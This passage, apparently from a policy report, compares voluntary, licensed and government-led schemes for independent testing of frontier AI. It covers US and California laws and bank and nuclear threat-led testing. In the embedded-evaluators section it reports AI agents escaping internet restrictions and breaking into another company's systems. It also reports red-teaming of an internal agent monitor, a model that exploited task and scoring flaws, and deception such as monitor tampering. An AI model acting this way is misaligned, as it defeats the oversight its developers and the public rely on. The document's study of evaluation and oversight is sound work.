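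The signatories do not say who should choose the threat scenarios. They come closest in the clause on retaliation, which protects evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods". An evaluator whose scenario the company dislikes could appeal to that clause, but the company might well call the scenario unreasonable, and nobody is responsible for settling the dispute.

### Four levels of assurance

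Readers also need to know how much confidence an evaluation deserves, since a week of prompting and a year of inspection can both end with "we found no serious problems". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers would know how thorough an audit was and what it could have missed.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
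|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
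| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra would be short even for AAL-1.

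The case for the higher levels is that an auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading picture of the company. The auditor might correctly find that the public version of a model is well protected, while the company's own staff use another version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions. Or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the model under test is the one the company uses, and at AAL-3 also monitors changes over several years.

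The levels mainly grade how far an auditor has to take the company's word, and they do not grade the threat scenario. An auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran a test exactly as it said, even if the test rested on the wrong scenario. Brundage and colleagues address this separately. They want auditors to set their own criteria instead of merely checking against the company's, and to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. The auditor would then choose the scenario instead of the company.

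However, they also want others to oversee the auditors. From AAL-2 upwards, they assume that auditors are accredited, and they ask the evaluation field to set up a programme to do this. They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. So their plan, the most detailed one for a profession of AI auditors, is voluntary only at its lowest level.

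### Evaluators inside the company

Developers increasingly use their most capable models in their own research, but evaluators who test a model from outside learn little about how the company uses its models internally. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should work in the company's offices, with much the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments.

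Evaluators have tried this at least twice. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated an incident at OpenAI. During internal testing, OpenAI's agents had escaped the restrictions on their internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had six days on site and could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

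Afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The White House document of 29 September is vaguer, since the outside auditor or evaluator promised in it could be a permanent team with full access or someone who reads the company's paperwork once a year.

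Charnock and colleagues think the main advantage of working on site is that evaluators can follow up what they find. They can ask an engineer why an alarm did not go off, and the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. If something goes wrong, the evaluators already know the systems and have permission to look at them. The company has to spend staff time on the evaluators and risks their coming across trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and temporarily barring them from working for a competitor.

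It recommends that embedded evaluators examine at least three things:

- whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its own AI agents
- whether the agents can get around the restrictions on them
- whether the models deceive people or otherwise pursue the wrong goals, at any stage from training to use.

Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive passages, but the evaluators would say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. The company would have to give a specific reason for denying them information. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, they could go to a government body as a last resort.

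This would change how evaluators identify threat scenarios. A tester outside the company has to imagine a threat before asking for the access to test it, while someone inside may come across it. For example, the attack on Hugging Face started in an internal test, where an outsider with a set of hacking puzzles would have had no reason to look.

Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is normal in nuclear power, banking and meat production. This shows that inspection is feasible, but many of the precedents they cite are statutes and regulations that require operators to let inspectors in. AI companies, by contrast, invite their evaluators and can presumably stop doing so.

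### The argument for voluntary rules

People who prefer voluntary rules point first to speed. Companies change their models and filters so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's findings can be out of date within days or weeks. Testing methods also change quickly. Not long ago, most testers typed a question and marked the answer, but now they may have to judge hours of work by a model with tools. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models without needing anyone's approval.

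The work also requires expertise, because much of it consists of judgements that would be hard to write into a rule. OpenAI gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first result was about 13 hours. METR's staff then read the model's work, found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Few people can do this well, and many of them work for developers or evaluators. A public body would have to recruit from the same small group, as the AI Security Institute has managed to do.

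Another argument is that it helps to have many independent views of a threat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a conclusion becomes more credible if several assessors reach it by different methods, and that if one of them finds a new risk, the company can change its plans. In the example of the gang that wants to lock a manufacturer's files, one evaluator might test the less skilled gang and find that the model helps, while another tests the more skilled one and finds no difference. A third might test whether an AI agent could carry out the attack with no gang at all. Readers would learn more from all three results than from any one of them. But this works only if the evaluators think of different threats, because if they all start from the same list, their agreement means much less than it appears to.

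### Weak evaluators and convenient scenarios

One objection is that nobody can reject a weak evaluator or a convenient scenario. Suppose the developer in this example hired only the evaluator who assumed the skilled gang. That evaluator would correctly find that the model makes no difference to the gang. But even if the evaluator had twenty days, excellent access and no conflict of interest, the public would learn nothing about the less skilled gang, which the model helps a great deal.

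A company can also decide that it doesn't need an outside evaluator at all. Charnock and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and that OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". Each company decides what its own wording means. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

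Supporters of voluntary rules can reasonably reply that companies want outside testing partly for their own benefit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such testing helps to validate the company's safety claims and protects against blind spots, which a weak test would not do. Publication should deal with many of the cases where a company still prefers a weak test. If evaluators state what claim they tested, on which system, with what budget and against what kind of attacker, as OpenAI recommends for such reports, readers can see when a scenario was conveniently easy and another evaluator can try a harder one. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors count it against a company if it refuses them access without a good reason.

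This reply works well for a poor test that someone has published, but less well for a threat that nobody tested, because there is no report in which others could notice the gap. To repeat a test properly, the second evaluator would also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which only the company can provide. Anyone can test the model with its safeguards on once it is public, but by then it is too late to influence the release.

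Many evaluators accept that voluntary rules won't be enough. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want conditions like theirs to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". A voluntary forum can standardize and codify conditions itself, but someone else would have to enforce them, because the forum can't make a company hire a better evaluator or test a less convenient scenario.

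## The view that governments should license private evaluators

Supporters of licensing want the government to make companies hire an evaluator and to bar weak evaluators from the work, but they don't want it to devise the tests. Under their plan, the law states an outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and private organisations compete to find good ways of testing for it. A public official decides which organisations are qualified and removes those that do poor work. California law and the main federal bill both call such an assessor an independent verification organization, or IVO.

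In the example of the gang that wants to lock a manufacturer's files, the law might say only that developers must keep the risk of severe cyberattacks acceptably low. One IVO might test this on a simulated company network, and another might run a trial in which novices attempt each step of the attack. The regulator wouldn't choose between the methods, but both would have to satisfy it. If results from the simulated network proved to predict real attacks poorly, the first IVO could lose its licence, and its clients would have to go to the second.

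State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the California law on IVOs, SB 813, and Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, sponsored it. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal version, the *FRONTIER Act*. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on legal and regulatory designs for AI, also favours this approach and has advised California on its next steps.

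McNerney argues that outside experts and academics can adapt standards quickly as the technology changes. His statement appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of his bill. Fathom praises the federal bill on similar grounds, saying it would set one public standard without requiring a single testing method by law, so licensed competitors could keep improving their methods.

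Licensing would deal with unwilling companies and weak evaluators. Whether it would also prevent convenient scenarios depends on how closely the government examines an IVO's methods before licensing it.

Some developers accept mandatory testing in principle. In 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic expected the law to require some outside testing eventually but wanted to work out the details by experiment. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

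### Two California laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that made California the first state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a law firm's guide published by Mondaq. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of IVOs. Neither law requires companies to be audited.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor has to file:

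- its name and contact details
- the California laws or regulations against which it audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services
- a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and the US standards agency, NIST.

Registered auditors must report significant changes in these details within 90 days and keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. A 12-month cooling-off rule bars them from assigning a former employee of the audited company to audit a matter for which that person had material responsibility there. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer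 the case to the state's attorney general.

This is registration rather than accreditation, because the filings describe an auditor's work but don't assess its quality. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly for this reason. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would encourage questionable audits. That criticism has some force, but even with a bare register, the state knows who is doing the work and can remove auditors who ignore a conflict of interest.

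AB 1405 also covers only part of the evaluators' work. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so someone who checks a company's compliance with that law would probably have to register. SecureBio's virology questions and Irregular's hacking challenges measure what a model can do, so they probably fall outside the definition unless a company uses them to show that it is obeying the law.

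To become an IVO under SB 813, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The second requirement could help with threat scenarios. An agency that asked applicants to justify their choice of test might well turn down the virologists who wrote several hundred accurate questions for the wrong scenario. After designation, however, the IVO would choose its own scenarios and report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, methods, funding, and changes in governance.

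McNerney's original bill came much closer to full licensing than later drafts did, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for handling specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own or escape. Designated bodies would have certified models as safe and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.

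Under the June 2026 draft, a new state commission would have written two standards for auditors to apply, one for compliance with the law and one for safety beyond what the law requires. The final law has neither the commission nor the legal presumption. It only makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit over harm from a model, not decisive. Companies therefore have less reason to hire an IVO, and because hiring one is voluntary, the scheme still depends on their goodwill.

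SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system. On 18 September, after the summer's incidents, Newsom shortened the timeline in Executive Order N-9-26. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on the auditor register.

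The order also set a two-month deadline for recommendations on tougher rules. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four proposals under consideration. One would make frontier companies host an IVO in their laboratories for regular audits, and another would have outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file with the state. The other two are an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of the incidents companies must report.

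### California's November recommendations

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

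These recommendations would take effect only if the Legislature passed them into law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) said in September that they could form the basis of a special legislative session. If enacted, they would make a voluntary scheme compulsory and divide the work as supporters of licensing want, with the state responsible for the standard and independent bodies for the testing.

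The main recommendations leave open whether the state would approve test procedures before assessors used them. How much this matters would depend largely on how specific the standards were. If a standard only required companies to prevent their models from seriously helping people make biological weapons, each assessor would choose its own scenarios, and without prior approval the state might not notice a bad one until it read the results. If the standard instead listed the tasks a model must fail, that list would in effect determine the scenarios.

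### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, is much more detailed. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large* frontier developer has also, over the previous three years, had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department, and hire an outside auditor every year.
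- A *very large* frontier developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO to assess it continuously, and this covers models it uses only internally.

The annual auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, while the IVO would judge whether that framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. A company that kept every promise in a weak framework could pass its audit and fail its IVO assessment. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings.

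A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan covering its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get problems fixed, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

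The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the other schemes to official approval of the tests. The Under Secretary could refuse a licence to an applicant whose plan for biological risk was a textbook quiz, whereas under AB 1405 the applicant would only describe the quiz on a form. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the plan to list threat scenarios. The Under Secretary could approve a plan to work backwards from severe outcomes with the help of specialists, without seeing who the attackers in any scenario would be. An IVO with an approved method could still assume that the attackers are skilled and miss how much the model helps unskilled ones.

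The Under Secretary could close part of this gap, because the bill calls for regulations that set minimum requirements for assessments. These could, for example, require every IVO to test scenarios with both unskilled and skilled attackers. The bill itself sets the broad threat models. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

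IVOs would get much better terms than most evaluators have now. A developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. At least every six months, an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't press for changes before the government saw it. The IVO would also have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

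### A standard that leaves much to the assessor

Licensing works best when the government defines the outcome clearly enough for everyone to tell whether an assessor got it right. The FRONTIER Act's definition is not clear enough for that. Under the Act, IVOs assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough protection that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

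Two IVOs could agree that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe and still reach opposite verdicts, because one expects the model to speed up medical research. Training in virology or hacking doesn't help to settle that disagreement. The IVO would then be deciding how much risk the public should accept, which under this view is the government's job. A numerical limit on risk would be clearer, but a regulator would need much firmer risk estimates than Murray and colleagues could offer to enforce one.

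Regulators would also struggle to tell good IVOs from bad ones by their results. Suppose the clients of a careful IVO have a combined 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those of a careless one have a 2% chance. Over five years, the careful IVO has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. Both records would most likely be clean, and a regulator who waited for a disaster would act too late.

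The bill partly allows for this, since the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, ideally with a different scenario. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, even if nobody had been harmed. It could keep the licence if it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Other grounds for withdrawal include a misleading plan, serious departures from the plan, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete.

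### The bill's effect on state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the clause is aimed at state safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

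California's two audit laws might survive on a plain reading of the clause, since AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors and SB 813 is voluntary. The November recommendations would be much less likely to survive, because they would impose the kind of developer duties that the bill reserves for the federal government. Much of California's plan depends on what Congress does with the bill.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was still in committee in mid-September. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with others in a package ready for a vote in December.

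### The schemes side by side

This table compares the two California laws with the two kinds of assessment in the federal bill.

| Scheme | Who must be assessed | Who admits evaluators | On what criteria | Who chooses the scenarios | Who can withdraw recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (law) | Nobody | California's Government Operations Agency, by registration | Complete filings; rules on conflicts of interest | The auditor and its client, where an audit uses scenarios at all | The agency |
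| SB 813 (law) | Nobody, though an audit may help a company in court | The same agency, by designation | Expertise in assessing AI risk and choosing methods; detailed criteria due by 1 May 2027 | The IVO | The agency, under procedures due on the same date |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Large and very large developers | Nobody; the developer picks an auditor | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest on either side | Mostly the developer, through its own framework | Nobody, as there is no licence |
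| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Very large developers | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by licence | Independence from the AI industry; a plan that is adequate in every element | The IVO, using methods the Under Secretary has approved | The Under Secretary |

In both IVO schemes, the government would decide which evaluators are competent, and the IVO would mostly decide which threats to test. Under the federal bill, the developer would still choose and pay its IVO.

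### Would a few licensed firms become a bottleneck?

Licensing would keep people out of a field with only a few dozen evaluators worldwide. The federal bill would admit only evaluators that can show independence from the AI industry, and many now depend on that industry. If only three firms qualified, developers might have to wait for assessments, and the firms could charge almost whatever they liked.

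Supporters can fairly reply that the federal bill requires IVOs only for the very largest developers, of which there are probably only a handful. The bill also doesn't make a company wait for an IVO's approval before releasing a model, so an overloaded IVO would usually delay only its own report. Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle either. At $5 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their higher levels of audit, three years of assessment would cost $15 million, or 0.15% of the $10 billion a company must have spent on AI development to fall into the top tier.

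The drafters also tried to help new firms enter the market. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. IVOs would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The risk of such lawsuits might otherwise deter firms, but immunity also removes one reason to be careful. Every year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and what prevents other firms from becoming IVOs.

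Demand should attract some newcomers too. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" as more states follow California. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as already meeting some of its rules on independence and reporting, so the state could soon have a supply of registered auditors. They would probably be good at examining a company's controls, but few accountants can tell whether a model would help someone culture a virus. Tests of dangerous capabilities need specialists, who are scarce, and registering more firms would do little to change that.

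Subcontracting might then just move the bottleneck to the subcontractors. Three IVOs could compete for clients while all hiring the same small team of biologists. The Under Secretary would see three licensed assessors, but the same team would supply all their biological scenarios, and any threat it overlooked would go untested at every company.

The bill guards against a shortage of IVOs mainly by delaying the duty to retain one. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO only once a year had passed since the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". But licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer. The others might then face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor they couldn't find. The government could decline to sue them, but it would be better to make each company's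 duty depend on whether an IVO is available to it.

Under the same rule, an Under Secretary who took "every element" of the plan literally might never find a plan adequate, given the unproven assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart identified in safety tests. Without a licensed IVO, the duty to retain one would never begin, and developers would have only their annual audits against their own frameworks. To start the system, the Under Secretary would have to accept imperfect plans. That is probably the right choice, but the licence would then certify that an IVO's methods are among the best available, a much weaker standard than the adequacy the bill asks for.

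California's November recommendations could create a worse shortage of assessors. Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment would need far more people than a report every six months, and even more if it applied to companies well below the frontier. If companies also had to pass each stage before starting the next, a shortage would delay their models.

In the federal scheme, a shortage of IVOs is more likely to weaken the regulator than to delay developers. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep IVOs honest. But with only three of them, revoking one licence could leave a third of the largest developers without an assessor, and the other two firms might have no staff to spare. The Under Secretary would be tempted to settle for a warning. The annual market study would show Congress the problem, but the threat of revocation is credible only if another firm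 has enough spare capacity to take over the work.

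## The view that a public authority should set or approve the scenarios

Supporters of a third view want a public authority to decide which threats evaluators test, a choice that both IVO schemes mostly leave to the assessors. The authority could write the threat scenarios itself or carry out *central review*, in which one body examines and approves each scenario before any evaluator uses it. Little of either exists in AI so far, but financial regulators have reviewed scenarios for simulated attacks on banks for more than a decade, and the American nuclear regulator tells power plants what kind of attacker to prepare for.

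One argument for this view is that governments have information about attackers that private evaluators lack. Ransomware gangs that target manufacturers usually fail to gain administrator control of the network, so evaluators test whether a model helps with that step. Suppose an intelligence agency has secretly learned that these gangs now buy administrators' passwords. The test would then measure help that the gangs no longer need, but a private evaluator relying on published cases would keep running it.

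A central body could also make results comparable. The same model can help a less skilled gang and make no difference to a more skilled one. Someone therefore has to make two companies' evaluators assume equally skilled gangs to find out which company's model is more dangerous.

Supporters also expect companies to choose mild scenarios for their own tests. Without being dishonest, a company could give the gang two weeks instead of two months, or give the manufacturer a slightly better security team, and easily defend either assumption. A public authority has less to gain from a reassuring result, although a government that wants its own country's AI companies to succeed may not be neutral.

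### Who takes part in a bank test

In threat-led testing, hired attackers try to break into a working bank, following scenarios based on intelligence about real criminals and hostile states. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have used a threat-led testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank takes the test when the regulators request it as part of normal supervision, when the bank volunteers and the regulators agree, or after a serious incident.

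The EU's equivalent is TIBER-EU, which national authorities adopt and adapt. The January 2025 edition, the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), also serves as a handbook for financial companies that must take such tests under DORA, an EU law on digital resilience.

A TIBER-EU test has five parties:

- The authority's *test manager* checks that the bank follows the rules, but does not run the test.
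- The bank's *control team* manages the test. Its members are the only employees who know that the test is happening.
- The *blue team* is everyone else at the bank, including the people who defend its network. They have to respond as they would to a real attack.
- The *intelligence provider*, always an outside company, studies who might attack the bank and how.
- The *red team* carries out the attacks. It is normally an outside company too.

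CBEST divides the work in much the same way, but a team from the regulators, including the bank's supervisors, takes the place of the test manager. The ECB strongly encourages authorities to keep supervisors off the test team because it wants banks to treat the test as a chance to learn.

The authority influences the test before anyone devises a scenario. In CBEST, the regulators name the services that the attackers should threaten, such as payments, and the bank proposes the computer systems behind them. In TIBER-EU, the bank proposes the critical functions to include and must explain any it leaves out. The test manager then validates the list.

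### How regulators admit the providers

For CBEST, banks may hire only companies that the Bank of England has accredited. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* also requires these companies to belong to CREST, a cyber-security membership body that enforces a code of conduct and investigates complaints. They must employ people who have passed CREST's examinations in managing threat intelligence or simulated attacks, and these people sign off all major work.

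TIBER-EU relies more on the bank. The ECB recommends accredited providers where feasible, but the bank checks them for competence and conflicts of interest and sends the evidence to the test manager. If the test manager finds that a provider falls short, the bank can't go ahead with the contract. In exceptional cases, a bank may use testers who don't meet the requirements if it takes steps to reduce the risk. The authority then records this in the certificate it issues at the end of the test.

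*Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, published by the Maltese financial regulator (MFSA) in June 2026, reproduces the minimum requirements that EU law sets for red teams and intelligence providers. A red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. An intelligence provider needs a manager with five years' experience, a colleague with two, and three references. A company that supplies both teams must keep their staff separate.

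Banks have complained that these requirements are too strict for a market with so few providers. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, also cites a May 2026 Bank of Italy paper that found a shortage of skilled people. The MFSA published its comparison partly to help authorities decide when experience under foreign schemes should count.

### From an intelligence report to an approved scenario

Suppose the test covers a bank's payment system. The intelligence provider looks at the bank from outside, as an attacker would, and finds employees' passwords from an old leak for sale. It also knows of a criminal group that recently used such passwords to enter two other banks and redirect payments. It then writes a fictional scenario, with every part based on evidence, in which the group logs in as an employee, reaches the payment system, and redirects a batch of payments.

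In CBEST, this phase takes about ten weeks. The provider writes one report on what an attacker could find out about the bank and another that describes the likely attackers and contains the scenarios. It discusses drafts with the bank and the red team and revises them. The regulators then have at least a week to read both reports before a three-hour "validation workshop". At the workshop, the provider presents its findings, the regulators comment, and the red team explains how it would carry out each scenario. The reports become final only when the provider has incorporated the regulators' comments.

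The guide is slightly unclear about who makes the final decision on the scenarios. It says that the regulator agrees the scenarios at the workshop, but its table of responsibilities has the bank's control group formally accept the reports and gives the regulator only "oversight". In practice, a bank could hardly proceed with a scenario that its regulator had rejected.

TIBER-EU gives the bank more choice at first and the authority a clearer veto later. The intelligence provider draws up a long list of scenarios with different attackers and methods, which together cover every critical function in the test. The head of the bank's control team selects at least three, and must consider the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views and the red team's opinion of what is feasible. Together, the selected scenarios must include an attack that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data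 and one that exposes confidential information, so a bank can't choose three versions of the attack it handles best.

The provider then writes up the selected scenarios in its final report, which the test manager must approve. The red team turns the scenarios into a detailed attack plan. The test manager and the control team must both approve the plan and any later changes to it.

One of the three scenarios may be a "scenario-X", which doesn't have to follow the record of any real attacker. The provider can use it to explore methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. The ECB allows only one per test because the other scenarios are supposed to show how the bank would cope with known threats.

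Neither scheme depends much on state secrets. Private companies write the scenarios, largely from public sources, commercial intelligence and what the bank tells them. The ECB suggests that a national intelligence agency review the general report on threats to a country's financial sector, but both the report and the review are optional. The bank schemes are therefore weak evidence that only a state knows enough to write a good scenario, and better evidence that regulators don't trust the tested party to choose the scenarios alone. The Bank of England tells providers to report a bank that tries to leave vulnerable systems out of the test, warns its defenders, or presses for a flattering report.

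### The attack and what follows

The red team attacks the bank's live systems. In TIBER-EU, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. CBEST allows about 14 weeks for final planning, the attack and the review, or longer if needed. The red team doesn't have to follow the plan step by step. If the stolen password no longer works, it can look for another way in, as a real criminal would.

If the red team is still stuck, the bank can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, with the authority's agreement. Real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal limits. Without help, a red team might spend the whole 12 weeks outside the network, and the bank would learn nothing about its internal defences.

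Neither test is graded pass or fail. In TIBER-EU, the attackers and defenders write separate reports, then go through the attack together step by step and discuss what else might have happened. The bank writes a summary and a plan to fix the weaknesses. If the authority approves both, it issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test without repeating it. The test manager can refuse this recognition if the bank or its providers broke the rules or compromised the test's secrecy.

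In CBEST, the process up to the repair plan takes about 9 to 12 months. The regulators comment on the plan and then check the bank's progress, usually for 6 to 12 months or longer. They also publish anonymised lessons for the rest of the sector, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025).

Some countries give their regulator a smaller role. The MFSA compared TIBER-EU with four schemes outside the EU and found that CBEST and Canada's I-CRT were the closest to it, mainly because the regulator leads the test in both. In Canada, the regulator starts the test, oversees it and follows up the results. Hong Kong's iCAST and Singapore's AASE also use intelligence and simulated attacks, but the MFSA found that regulators don't lead them in the same way. The Association of Banks in Singapore, an industry body, wrote the Singaporean guidelines. The MFSA compared only procedures,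 so its findings can't show whether banks in London or Toronto face harder scenarios than those in Hong Kong or Singapore.

### When the authority defines the attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further than the bank regulators. Its *design basis threat* describes the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defend against. In the public version, they are well trained and dedicated, and may work in several teams, use vehicle bombs, and have help from someone inside the plant. The public version also includes cyberattacks, but the exact numbers and weapons are secret. The commission regularly tests each plant's guards against a mock attacking force.

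The design basis threat supports the argument for comparability much better than the bank schemes do. Each bank's scenarios are tailored to that bank, so its results are of little use for comparing it with other banks. Nuclear plants differ in layout and staff, but they all have to prepare for attackers of the same strength.

The commission's rules also don't require a plant's owner to defend it against an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because that is the government's job. AI developers have no similar limit on their responsibility. Each company currently decides mostly for itself whether its safeguards must stop a small criminal gang, a large one, or the intelligence service of a major state.

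An AI authority could use this idea without writing whole scenarios. It might define a lone novice, a criminal gang and a state agency, each with a stated level of skill, budget, time and access to other models. Evaluators would still work out the steps of each attack and build the tests, but they could no longer leave out the attacker whom the model helps most.

### What governments do for AI

The EU has the most developed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks these models pose. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

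The company, not the authority, writes the scenarios for each risk. Under the Code, their number and level of detail need only be appropriate. By the time it releases the model, the company describes its risk modelling in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can then object to a scenario, but the company will usually have finished the tests based on it.

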